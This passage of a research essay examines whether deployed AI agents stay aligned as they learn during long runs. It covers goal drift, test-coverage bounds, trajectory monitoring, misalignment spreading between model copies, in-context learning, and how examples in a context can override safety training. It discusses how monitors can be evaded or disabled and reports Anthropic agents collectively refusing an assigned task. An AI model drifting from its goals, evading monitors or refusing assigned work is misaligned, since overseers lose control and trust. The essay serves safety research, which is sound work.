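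The agent might reach a harmless answer, that its goal is to be helpful and honest, as its developers intended. Or it might conclude that following instructions only meant acting on earlier text in its context, which it could write itself, without any human. Herd thinks nobody can yet predict which conclusion it will reach. Reasoning also leads the agent to consider hypothetical situations that its training never included, such as being in charge of its own affairs.

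Herd argues that training on long tasks may not prevent an agent from changing its goals in use. An agent that abandons its task in training earns no reward, but once it has stopped changing its goals there, it no longer incurs that penalty, and further training does little to strengthen its resistance. A stronger temptation in use could then overcome what it learned. The same training also rewards persistence with a wide variety of goals, so it could make the agent persist with a revised one.

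A new belief can also change what a goal requires, even if the goal stays the same. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) gives the example of an agent that comes to believe "people" includes some animals or AIs, so its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people requires different actions. Herd suggests that the context alone may hold enough to cause such shifts. Herd also mentions reports of long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but had not investigated those reports closely.

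Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an AI might revise its values. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to treat them as special cases of something simpler and broader. For example, a person might start from ordinary moral intuitions and become a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare. An AI that valued both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over people. Ngo thinks novel inputs could trigger the process, so it might begin only after release. Ngo compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

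Most of Ngo's account concerns changes that gradient descent makes to the weights. Within a single run, the model can reach the simpler value only by reasoning its way to it. Ngo also expects models to tend to keep their existing values, perhaps more strongly than humans do, because large networks have less need to simplify. Conclusions reached in one context also used to disappear when that context ended. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that persistent memory is changing this, which would also remove the last-mover advantage developers have had over a model's behaviour.

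There is little direct evidence that models revise their goals by reflecting on them. In September 2025, Herd found no experiments on what happens when models reason about their top-level goals. The closest was a 2024 study of whether models of GPT-4's generation moved sensibly from subgoals to the goals above them. In 2026, *angles of attack for continual learning safety* still listed realistic goal shifts as a topic for research. The hypothesis is plausible, but so far it has much less evidence than Millière's claim that prompts can defeat alignment training.

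### Why generalization usually works

For any learner, many rules fit the data equally well, yet neural networks usually generalize. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes this point against people who expect training to produce scheming AIs because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Any function that gets those 992 right fits the training data perfectly, whatever it does on the rest, and almost all such functions fail on new problems. Yet networks trained this way do generalize, even though a count of the possible functions would predict failure. They are also able to represent the functions that fail. By rewarding failure on held-out data, researchers have deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect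 in training and no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, even when nearby weights would give rise to them.

This defeats any argument that treats all procedures compatible with training as equally likely, but the argument from two readings doesn't depend on that assumption. The new addition problems came from the same range as the training problems. Both complaints agents would also score perfectly on new complaints handled with the old software, so that kind of success can't tell the two agents apart. Belrose and Pope also cite more relevant evidence that training performance predicts performance on tests that look fairly different, but a test can reveal the wrong reading only if the two readings lead to different results on it. Lowering a count is also a simple goal, unlike the haphazard functions that training avoids.

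Herd accepts the criticism of crude counting and suggests comparing the intended goal with all other plausible goals combined. Herd suspects that the intended goal is less likely, but calls this estimate "incredibly inexact".

Belrose and Pope also doubt that we can infer much about a system's conduct from an objective inside it. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given more plans to choose from, it would pick ones such as constantly cleaning the surgical room and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators. That is a fair point against scheming, but patients would still go untreated, and more optimization would make the result worse. Belrose and Pope prefer to treat goals as summaries of behaviour. The two-readings problem remains under that view, because it requires only two policies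 that act alike on the training histories and differently on others.

A video game experiment supports both sides. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the problem went away. The agent learned a simple unintended goal when the training data did not distinguish it from the intended one, but a small share of episodes that did was enough to correct it.

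For a complicated goal, a developer may need far fewer such cases than there are simpler objectives to rule out, because one case can rule out many. Hubinger and colleagues consider training in which every objective that is easier to learn than the intended one conflicts with it somewhere. If the intended objective takes k bits to describe, there are about 2ᵏ shorter ones, or roughly a billion when k is 30, so they expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with k. But if each case eliminated half of the remaining objectives, 30 cases would be enough for that billion. The coin experiment is encouraging in this respect, as is the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that training a model to give ethical advice improved its conduct as an agent.

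But a developer has to know where the readings would lead to different behaviour to choose such situations deliberately, and in the complaints example that depended on a command the shop added after release. Belrose and Pope themselves regard it as an open question which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations, and how those patterns affect an agent's behaviour over the long term.

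## The case that oversight must continue during use

The agent's developers could not have tested before release how it would behave once the shop added a "close" command to its complaints software. But anyone could have tested this on the day of the installation, by giving the agent a few invented complaints and watching which command it chose. Some researchers argue that this kind of testing has to continue while a model works. They think training and testing before release do limit what a model will pursue, but only in situations like those the developers examined, and a long run can take the model into different ones.

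### What a clean test record guarantees

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model that failed 0.1% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so it applies even if the model has an unintended objective. But it carries over to use only if contexts come up there in the same proportions as in the tests.

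Let T(c) be the share of tests that have context c, U(c) the share of use that has it, and f(c) the chance that the model fails in it. The failure rate is Σ T(c)f(c) in the tests and Σ U(c)f(c) in use. If no context is more than 50 times as common in use as in the tests, then

Σ U(c)f(c) ≤ 50 × Σ T(c)f(c) ≤ 50 × 0.1% = 5%.

For example, suppose that in one test in 50 a coding agent gets a program that keeps failing its checks, and that customers turn out to use the agent only on such programs. Only about 60 of the 3,000 tests were relevant, and passing all 60 supports a bound of about 5%. To restore the 0.1% bound, evaluators would need 150,000 tests with the original mix of programs, or 3,000 tests that all use failing programs.

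If a context never came up in the tests, T(c) is zero and there is no bound. The model could fail in that context every time and still have the same clean record. Any confidence about such contexts must rest on reasons to expect the model to behave in them as it does in familiar ones, and the other two views disagree about those reasons.

A test can hardly include a context in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it. In *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic separates misalignment that shows up across many inputs from misalignment that depends on a narrow context. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the narrow context could be this confidence.

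Evaluators also search deliberately for failures instead of sampling typical use. This finds more problems but doesn't measure how common they are. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from one such search because it targeted interesting failures and often tailored scenario details to particular models.

### How a long run makes its own contexts

A chatbot that answers single questions gets its contexts from its users, but an agent produces much of its own history hₜ as it works. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The environment may react to what the system did, as when a user answers a reply, or the system may pick its own next input, for instance by choosing a tool. Either way, an early choice affects what the agent sees for the rest of the run.

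This feedback does not break the statistical bound by itself. Since the weights are fixed, the model chooses its next action with the same probabilities whenever it has the same history, in a test or in use. When we compare how often a history occurs in the two settings, the probabilities of the actions cancel, leaving

U(hₜ)/T(hₜ) = U(g)/T(g) × Π U(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)/T(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ),

where the product runs over the t steps. If the test environment responded exactly as the real one does, and the goals came up equally often, every ratio would be 1. The bound would then hold for runs as long as those in the tests.

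In practice, test environments are imperfect copies of the conditions of use, and the errors multiply. If each response can be up to 10% more likely in use than in the tests, a sequence of t responses can be up to 1.1ᵗ times more likely. In the worst case, that factor is about 50 after 41 steps and over 1,000 after 73, by which point the bound of 0.1% has grown past 100% and no longer excludes anything. If the model's conduct depends on only a few features of the history, as a good bandit player's choices depend only on its tallies, then evaluators need to match only those features, but they would have to know which ones they are. If every test stops after an hour, there is no bound on what the model does after that.

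### Testing how behaviour develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a system's behaviour changes with experience. They describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse certain requests or answer honestly). Evaluators today mostly measure both at release. After that, different people use different copies for different tasks, so the copies can develop differently.

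The argument covers learning within one context, memory stored outside the model, and changes to the weights. Even learning within one context already causes problems, because models lose accuracy in very long contexts and their safety behaviour can weaken enough for a user to get around it. These changes can be unintentional. For instance, a coding system that helps a security researcher could become fluent in attack techniques through legitimate work. Filters that run during use may miss such changes because developers calibrate them on the model as it was at release.

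Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to map the behaviours a system could develop and to forecast how a particular copy will develop. For the first task they propose trajectory elicitation sandboxes, which are controlled environments where many copies of a system work and learn for long periods. Evaluators can script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, from real or simulated people, or from the system's own reflection. At regular intervals the evaluators pause the learning to test the system's capabilities and propensities, then resume it.

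This is fairly easy within a single context. Evaluators can copy the history after every hundred steps and add a test to the end of each copy, leaving the original run undisturbed. For the complaints agent, they could offer the "close" command at the start, after 100 complaints and after 500, repeating the test many times at each point. An agent that always settles problems at the start but sometimes hides them after 500 complaints would pass an ordinary evaluation and fail this one. However, the added test may look out of place in a long history, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

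The second tool is a predictive monitor, which learns from the sandbox records. Each record contains the system's state, what happened next, and how the system behaved when evaluators tested it later. From many such records, the monitor learns to forecast events such as a propensity crossing a danger threshold, whereas an output filter can react only after a bad output appears. The monitor's forecasts should be calibrated, so that events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. It should also raise an alarm when a run becomes hard to predict.

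Both tools might fail. Tiny differences between two runs could grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If they doubled every ten steps, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 steps. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and every sandbox run could settle into a harmless one while a rare sequence of inputs leads to another. Well-behaved runs cannot rule out either problem, however many there are, although one pair of diverging runs can demonstrate the first.

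Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody knows how serious these problems are in practice. Their position paper includes no experiments to settle this, and they want evaluators to start collecting evidence on today's systems. They also suggest designs that would help, such as a limit on how much experience a system can accumulate, and circuit-breakers that pause its learning or undo some of it. Within a single context, a developer can limit experience by ending the run after a fixed number of steps, and can undo learning by restarting the run from an earlier point.

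### The last-mover advantage

The amount of trouble caused by learning after release depends on where the system stores what it learns. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and their co-authors say that safety measures have so far had a last-mover advantage, because nothing changes the model's weights after developers finish alignment training and tests. If a model kept learning during use, that learning would come last and could undo the developers' work.

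They consider the risks much worse when the changes are unbounded and opaque. Unbounded changes can take a system arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, and people can't read opaque changes as they could read changes written in, for example, a text file.

| Where the system keeps what it learns | How far it can accumulate | Can people read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
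| One context | Until the context is full or the run ends | Yes, if someone keeps the log | End the run or delete text |
| Text files kept between runs | For months | Yes | Edit or delete the files |
| The weights | No fixed limit | Not reliably | Restore an older copy and lose later learning |

Learning in one context is therefore mostly the safer kind. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez makes a similar comparison. If a model retrieves harmful information, someone can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Barez also treats an evaluation of a model with frozen weights as valid until the next update, which is too generous because the evaluation covers only contexts like those in the tests. Barez's later paper with Pacchiardi includes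 in-context learning among the things that evaluations miss.

The size and lifespan of a single context limit how much a model can learn in it and how long that learning lasts, but not how badly the model can behave. As Millière's examples showed, a few demonstrations of harmful answers can be enough to override safety training. People may also read a context without seeing how it will affect the model. But the next run can start from the same tested weights with an empty context, provided nothing harmful has left the first context.

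### Misalignment that spreads

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by Alex Mallen, is about what happens when that condition fails. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, and risk reports are AI companies' assessments of the dangers of their own models. Mallen thinks these reports rely too heavily on tests before release. A model might adopt a harmful goal only in a rare situation, such as when someone gives it an especially ambitious real-world task, and the goal could then spread to other copies of the model.

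The simplest way for a goal to spread between copies of a model is through text. One copy could leave traces of its goal in shared code or on the internet, and other copies could pick up the goal when those traces enter their contexts. A more capable model could start copies of itself that nobody monitors, and these could alter the prompts or memory files of other copies. A long-term harmful goal is particularly likely to spread, because it is more likely to succeed if more copies work towards it.

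Mallen considers this the most plausible way for many copies of a model to come to work consistently against their developers in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models. A model that changes only in a rare situation after release can pass its tests without hiding anything, while one that became deceptive during training would have to get through most of them undetected.

Mallen compared company reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Muse Spark. Only Anthropic's explicitly discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic argued that copies of its model communicate mainly through text, which automated monitors and employees read, so someone would probably notice if a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of copies over a few days. Mallen largely agrees, but points out that the argument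 depends partly on the model being bad at planning in secret, and expects that weakness to disappear soon.

Mallen asks Anthropic to list spread between copies during use as a separate route to catastrophe, and to assess whether a model's motivations stay stable after release. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the eight routes in Anthropic's August 2026 report, and spread between copies is not one of them. But Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

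The same report describes a mild case of spread. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic had told several agents to look for training data that would make models misbehave without human reviewers noticing. One agent wrote in their shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused the task too. A human supervisor discovered this three days later while checking why progress was slow. The refusals were arguably reasonable, and someone noticed within days, as Anthropic had predicted for harmful information. But the supervisor noticed only after the agents had stopped their assigned work, even though the explanation was in plain text.

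### Cost, realism and what the view concedes

Continued oversight can require a lot of testing. Repeating 3,000 tests after each step of a 1,000-step run would take three million tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that constant retesting is infeasible, so they want monitors that can forecast trouble. Barez suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state and automatically retesting it when it exceeds those limits. Within a single run, a new tool or a history longer than any in the tests could trigger retesting, as the shop's "close" command would have.

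Automated systems can read transcripts on a very large scale, but people can review far fewer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after that year's incidents. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the August risk report, Claude models monitor much of the company's internal use, and researchers then review about 50 runs a week by hand. A filtering stage between these two steps cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine detections.

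Patchy monitoring can still be useful if misbehaviour tends to recur. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic considers a model that attacks with the same probability p at each of n independent opportunities. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is largest at p = 1/n and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. So even a model with the ideal p for attacking only once would more probably attack never or at least twice, and repeated attacks give monitors more chances. The argument doesn't apply if the first attack disables the monitoring. It also gives little comfort if the first attack does irreversible damage, because most of this monitoring happens after the event.

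A second objection is that the tests may be unrealistic. Subramani, Arike and their co-authors cite Mallen's point that evaluators could build an artificial memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of work. This objection is much weaker for a single context, which usually covers minutes or hours. Evaluators can also start their tests from real histories. Anthropic did this with data from an internal pilot of Mythos Preview, which brings the mix of situations in the tests closer to that in real use. But it expected the remaining risk from context-dependent misalignment to come from changes in how its staff used the model, such as new software around it that brought out behaviour nobody had seen before. Pilot data collected before such a change cannot cover the new contexts it creates.

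This view concedes the sceptics' main point for contexts unlike any in the tests. Developers have to keep checking a model during use because their earlier work did not settle what it would pursue there. But that work still determines how many failures the later checks have to catch. Suppose a monitor detects nine failures out of ten. Over 100,000 runs, a model that fails 0.1% of the time produces 100 failures, and the monitor misses about 10. If the model failed 10% of the time, the monitor would miss about 1,000, and reviewers would have to handle the 9,000 it detected.

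Many of the monitors are language models themselves, so they also depend on training-time oversight. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time repeats the same short task, so developers can test it beforehand in contexts much like those it will be used in. They have less assurance when an agent's run produces a transcript unlike anything in those tests.

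## Do models recognize trained tasks or learn new ones in context?

Tests of the tasks an agent practised in training are a good guide to what it will do on a long run if it only draws on those tasks, but a much poorer guide if it is learning something that training never contained. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in 2020, when people were trying to explain why GPT-3, an early large language model, did better at a task after seeing a few examples of it. Demski thought that GPT-3's training set would tightly constrain its behaviour if the examples helped it recognize a task it already knew. If GPT-3 was learning something new from the examples, he thought the training set would constrain it much less, and it would have more room to pursue an unintended goal capably.

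The writer nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was unlikely to be learning arithmetic from a prompt that contained several solved sums followed by an unsolved one. On this account, GPT-3 had already learned arithmetic in training, and the solved sums only indicated that the task was arithmetic.

Demski used the weather to show how recognition can gradually become learning. If rain in the training data always lasts two days, a model can learn that rule and need the context only to tell whether rain has started. If rain becomes more likely the longer it has rained, the model's forecasts of rain will improve as it sees more wet days in a row, which looks a little like learning. If the pattern itself keeps changing, for example from alternating wet and dry days to two wet days after every dry one, the model can do well only by working out the current pattern from recent days. It then resembles a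 general learning procedure, although it is still just a good model of weather sequences.

Demski had leaned towards thinking that recognizing and learning are really different, but in the discussion with Shah described a fuzzy spectrum with no clear dividing line. A program that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is would be far towards the recognition end. Shah found this reasonable. Demski also expected AI systems to keep moving towards the learning end, and Shah didn't see how else one could think about it.

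Demski expected weaker constraint at the learning end because of an intuition that training is usually a better guide to cases between the training examples (interpolation) than to cases outside them (extrapolation). Researchers can test this in small models by training them on some tasks and evaluating them on others.

### How fixed weights can hold a learning algorithm

A model at the learning end must have weights that contain some procedure for learning from the context. The attention layer that carries out a step of gradient descent showed that this is possible. With a step size of 0.4, it predicted 6 for an input of 3 after seeing the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). If the pairs are (1, 5) and (2, 10) instead, the same weights give 15. Both predictions are correct, although the weights contain neither the slope of 2 nor the slope of 5.

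But training also fixed the step size. If the inputs are 2 and 4 and the answers are 4 and 8, the slope is still 2 and the right prediction is still 6, but the layer now predicts 24. The step size of 0.4 worked before only because the average squared input was 2.5, and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. So a network can learn new rules in context and still depend on assumptions it acquired in training.

The networks in that work had trained specifically on regression problems. Language models train to predict the next token, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for the same thing in small transformers that predicted the next item in a sequence. Simulated systems generated the sequences. In the simplest case, a linear rule turned each state s of the system into the next. The researchers' hypothesis was that the network builds its own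 linear rule Φ as it reads, and improves it by gradient descent on

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

where the sum runs over the steps seen so far.

To do this, a network has to pair each item with the one before it, although it receives them separately. The hypothesis therefore predicted that early layers would learn to combine neighbouring items. After training, a simple linear readout could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When each observation revealed only part of the system's state, the readout could recover items from further back, which a network would need to work out the rest of the state. Von Oswald's group reports that later layers then carried out gradient-based learning, and that the same mechanism could learn other tasks from examples.

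Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analysed mathematically when training produces such a learner, using a single linear attention layer that predicts sequences of the form xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ. If the coordinates of the starting point are independent, have the same distribution and average to zero, and some technical conditions hold, training converges to a layer that performs exactly one step of gradient descent. This condition on the starting point is sufficient, but they did not prove it necessary. They showed that without it or some added structure in the weights, the trained layer will generally not perform ordinary gradient descent.

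Even when the learner emerges, it may predict badly. Zheng and colleagues found that it predicts the sequences correctly if and only if a stricter condition holds, which starting points drawn from a standard normal distribution do not meet. A one-dimensional example suggests why. If the rule is to multiply by −1, a sequence that starts at 1 goes 1, −1, 1 and one that starts at 2 goes 2, −2, 2. With step size η, one gradient step from zero estimates the multiplier as −η for the first sequence and −4η for the second. No single step size gives −1 for both, and starting points drawn from a normal distribution vary in size in the same way.

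### Evidence from large models

According to sceptics, nobody has shown that large language models learn this way. In the early regression work, gradient descent matched one-layer linear networks almost perfectly. It matched deeper linear networks well only after the researchers added an adjustable transformation of the data, and it matched networks with standard, nonlinear attention less closely.

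Another group compared in-context learning in GPT models with a step of fine-tuning on the same examples. The two produced attention patterns with a similarity of at most 0.687, where 1 means identical. The group also rewrote the equation for attention to look like a gradient update. Critics replied that this rewriting works for any linear attention layer, whatever it has learned, so it is not evidence about what the model does.

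Many prompts also don't require learning of this kind. If a prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's, fitting to those three answers can't produce "Berlin", so the model must have learned it in training. The examples help by showing that the question calls for a plain answer rather than, say, another question about capitals.

These objections are specific to gradient descent, and a language model could learn from its context by some other method. An early experiment suggests that GPT-3 did. The experimenter rescaled a well-known set of iris measurements, so that the model could not simply recall the numbers, and put 75 labelled flowers in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model then classified new flowers with 95.7% accuracy, matching a standard statistical method. On nine invented problems with two categories each, it averaged 76%. When the experimenter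 replaced every digit with an arbitrary letter, it averaged about 60%, where guessing would score roughly half. GPT-3 evidently relied partly on what it had learned about numbers in training, but it could still learn something from meaningless symbols.

Video generators show the same ability. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) invented a colour transformation to rule out familiarity with the task. The transformation set each pixel's red value to 255 minus the old blue value, left green unchanged, and set blue to the old red value shifted by 128. The prompt always stated this rule in full. Without an example, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 usually produced a picture further from the correct one than the unedited original was. On still images, one example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and using four examples instead of one reduced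 it further in 28 of the 32.

Hochlehnert and colleagues associate a sharp gain from one example with recognizing a trained task, and steady gains from further examples with learning a new one. They found both patterns, sometimes on the same task. But they caution that these patterns can't distinguish recognition from learning without controlled experiments, since extra examples could also make a familiar task easier to recognize. They also don't expect examples to give a model entirely new capabilities.

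### How far learning reaches beyond the training tasks

Small models allow much better control, because researchers can choose every task in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a random linear rule with eight weights, and each context contained up to 16 noisy examples of one rule. In the main comparison, every transformer trained on about 128 million sequences, regardless of the number of tasks.

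They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. One assumes the rule in the context is on the list of training rules. The other, ridge regression, allows for any rule. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 2 and 5, and the context gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), which fit a slope of 3. With the same noise level as in the experiment, the list predictor assigns nearly all the probability to a slope of 2 and predicts 6 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 2.86 and predicts about 8.6, close to the correct 9.

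With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the list predictor and did badly on new rules. With more rules they behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 they did as well as ridge regression on new rules far from any in training. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, longer training on the same rules made a transformer more like the list predictor. Above it, longer training made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the list predictor would have had a lower training error.

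This complicates the account by Mikulik and colleagues, in which a context only reweights the possibilities that training supplied. The transformers above the threshold solved rules that an ideal reasoner with the training list as its prior would have given zero probability. The threshold also rose fairly slowly, from about 2¹⁴ rules for eight weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of weights. A developer with a complete list of the training tasks could therefore still underestimate what a model can learn to do in context.

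However, all the new rules were linear and came from the same distribution as the training rules. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested whether transformers could handle new kinds of function. They trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from one family, a transformer chose the right family and predicted almost as well as one trained on that family alone. But when the examples came from the sum of a line and a sine wave, with both contributing substantially, its predictions were erratic. Its predictions were also poor for sine waves with frequencies that rarely occurred in training.

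Later work partly reconciles these results. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), each task is a linear rule with ten weights, which can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. The researchers trained 12 transformers, each on the rules within some angle of a fixed arrow, and tested them on rules from the whole sphere. Transformers trained on angles below about 120° did well only on rules in or near their training region. Those trained on larger angles solved rules everywhere on the sphere about equally well. When the examples were noisy, the threshold was about 135°.

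In ten dimensions, these angles cover more of the sphere than one might expect.

| Angle from the central rule | Share of all rules included in training | Success on the remaining rules |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | Limited |
| 105° | 78% | Limited |
| 120° | 94% | Good from about here, without noise |
| 135° | 99% | Good from about here, with noise |

The transformers extrapolated, since the excluded rules were the ones most nearly opposite to the central rule. But they could do this only once training covered all but about 6% of the possible rules.

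Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, propose that which new rules a model can learn in context depends on the span of its training rules, meaning every rule one can build by scaling them and adding them together. If some training rules use inputs 1 and 2 and others use inputs 2 and 3, a model could learn a new rule that uses inputs 1 and 3, but not one that depends on input 4. Kwon and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single linear attention layer, and their experiments extend it to nonlinear transformers. The span can't be the full explanation, because transformers trained on narrow regions of Goddard's sphere still specialized, even though each region spans all ten dimensions.

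These boundaries are hard to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues note that nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure its diversity, and Kwon and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that in-context learning on language data generally succeeds only within the training distribution. Because a language model was trained on an enormous variety of tasks, many instructions that look new may fall within the range of those tasks. A developer has no way to check whether a particular instruction does.

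### New skills and new goals

Training fixed the goal in all of these regression experiments, as it did for the bandit networks. A transformer that works out a slope of 3 has learned something new about its task, but it uses that knowledge to predict accurately, as it did in training. The experiments therefore show that a model can acquire skills that its training tasks did not include, but they don't show that it can acquire goals this way.

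*Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* describes an agent that forms plans internally, although nobody built a planning procedure into it. The plans predict the long-term effects of the agent's actions. Changing the plans inside the network changed the agent's behaviour, so the plans were guiding its actions. The planning resembled a search that works forwards from the present and backwards from the goal at the same time. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, presents another such network as an example for studying mesa-optimizers.

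This undermines the argument that the optimizers inside small networks only fit predictions to data. It also provides the evidence of internal search that Shah found missing from the bandit work. But a network's ability to plan well towards the goal it was trained on is not evidence that it can adopt a different one.

A language model differs because its instructions can specify the goal as well as the task. It might treat a new goal as the nearest one it practised, much as the list predictor used a slope of 2 when the data fitted 3. For the complaints agent, the nearest practised goal might be to help customers. It would then follow the intended meaning of an instruction to bring the number of open complaints to zero. An agent that learns new goals in context could instead form a more exact goal, perhaps to lower the counter, from the instruction and the available commands.

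Recognizing a trained pattern can also lead to bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in their test scenarios because it fell back on patterns from fiction about AI. If so, the training set constrained the model quite tightly, but to the wrong pattern. Demski's distinction concerns how closely a model follows its training, and a model that follows it closely can still behave badly because ordinary text includes plenty of behaviour that developers don't want.

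A model that learns new tasks in context doesn't necessarily escape the limits that developers set. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved its own conduct when it had a goal and tools. Oversight could work even for a model that learns its tasks entirely in context, if the limits carried over to every new goal that the model could pursue competently. The danger, which also worried Shah, is that the model could competently pursue goals that the limits don't carry over to.

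### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to vary the goal as systematically as Goddard's group varied the rule. They could build an artificial world with ten measurable outcomes, z₁ to z₁₀, and define each goal by how much it values each outcome:

R = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀.

The angle between two sets of weights would then measure how different the two goals are. A language model might recognize familiar outcomes such as money, so the world and its vocabulary would have to be new, like the colour transformation in the video experiment.

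The researchers would train agents on goals from part of this space. They would also train them never to take one particular action, such as switching off a log of their actions, even when doing so would raise the score. They would then describe goals from the rest of the space to the agents, choosing goals whose best actions differ from those for the most similar goal from training. Otherwise, an agent that mistook the new goal for the trained one would behave the same as an agent that understood the new goal.

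For each new goal, the researchers would record how well the agent did and how often it switched off the log. If agents kept acting on the nearest practised goal, they would be recognizing goals rather than learning them. If they pursued the new goals well and left the log on as reliably as before, the limit would have held for agents that were learning, as people who think training sets the limits would expect. If they still pursued goals far from the practised ones competently but switched off the log more often, Demski's concern would be justified.

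About 800 runs at each distance would usually be enough to distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 3%. The researchers would also need to vary how many goals the agents practised, since Raventós and colleagues' results suggest that agents might behave quite differently above and below a threshold. They could repeat the measurements at several points in long runs to separate the effect of an unfamiliar goal from that of a long history.

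## Does alignment training remove a behaviour or only make it less likely at first?

Suppose developers train an agent never to switch off the log of its actions, and it passes every test. The training may have removed this tendency, or it may only have made the behaviour very unlikely at the start of a run. Short tests cannot distinguish the two, but a test with a long context might, if the context contains material that favours the behaviour. Millière argues that examples in a context can undo alignment training, but doesn't specify how many examples it would take or how much it would help to improve the training. A short calculation gives a rough answer to both questions.

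### Prior odds and evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat a model reading examples much as Mikulik and colleagues treated their agents, as a Bayesian reasoner that weighs up possible tasks. Take just two: an unwanted behaviour B, and the behaviour G that developers trained. Let ρ be the prior of B. If an example has probability P⁺ under B and P⁻ under G, seeing it multiplies the odds of B by P⁺/P⁻. After n similar, independent examples,

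P(B | examples) / P(G | examples) = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (P⁺ / P⁻)ⁿ.

Real examples vary in length and in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn, where K is the model's learning efficiency. When K is 1, every example counts in full, and when K is 0.1, ten examples count as one. If q is the resulting probability of B, the chance that the model's next answer matches the examples is

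qP⁺ + (1 − q)P⁻,

which researchers can measure.

Suppose the ratio P⁺/P⁻ is 2 and K is 1. If B has a prior of one in a thousand, its odds are 1 to 999. Ten examples multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes B slightly more likely than G. If the prior is one in a million, it takes about 20 examples to reach that point, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million.

| Examples | Prior 1 in 1,000, K = 1 | Prior 1 in 1,000,000, K = 1 | Prior 1 in 1,000, K = 0.1 |
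|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.2% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% | 0.4% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 97% | 0.56% |

In general, B becomes the more likely of the two after

n = ln[(1 − ρ)/ρ] / [K ln(P⁺/P⁻)]

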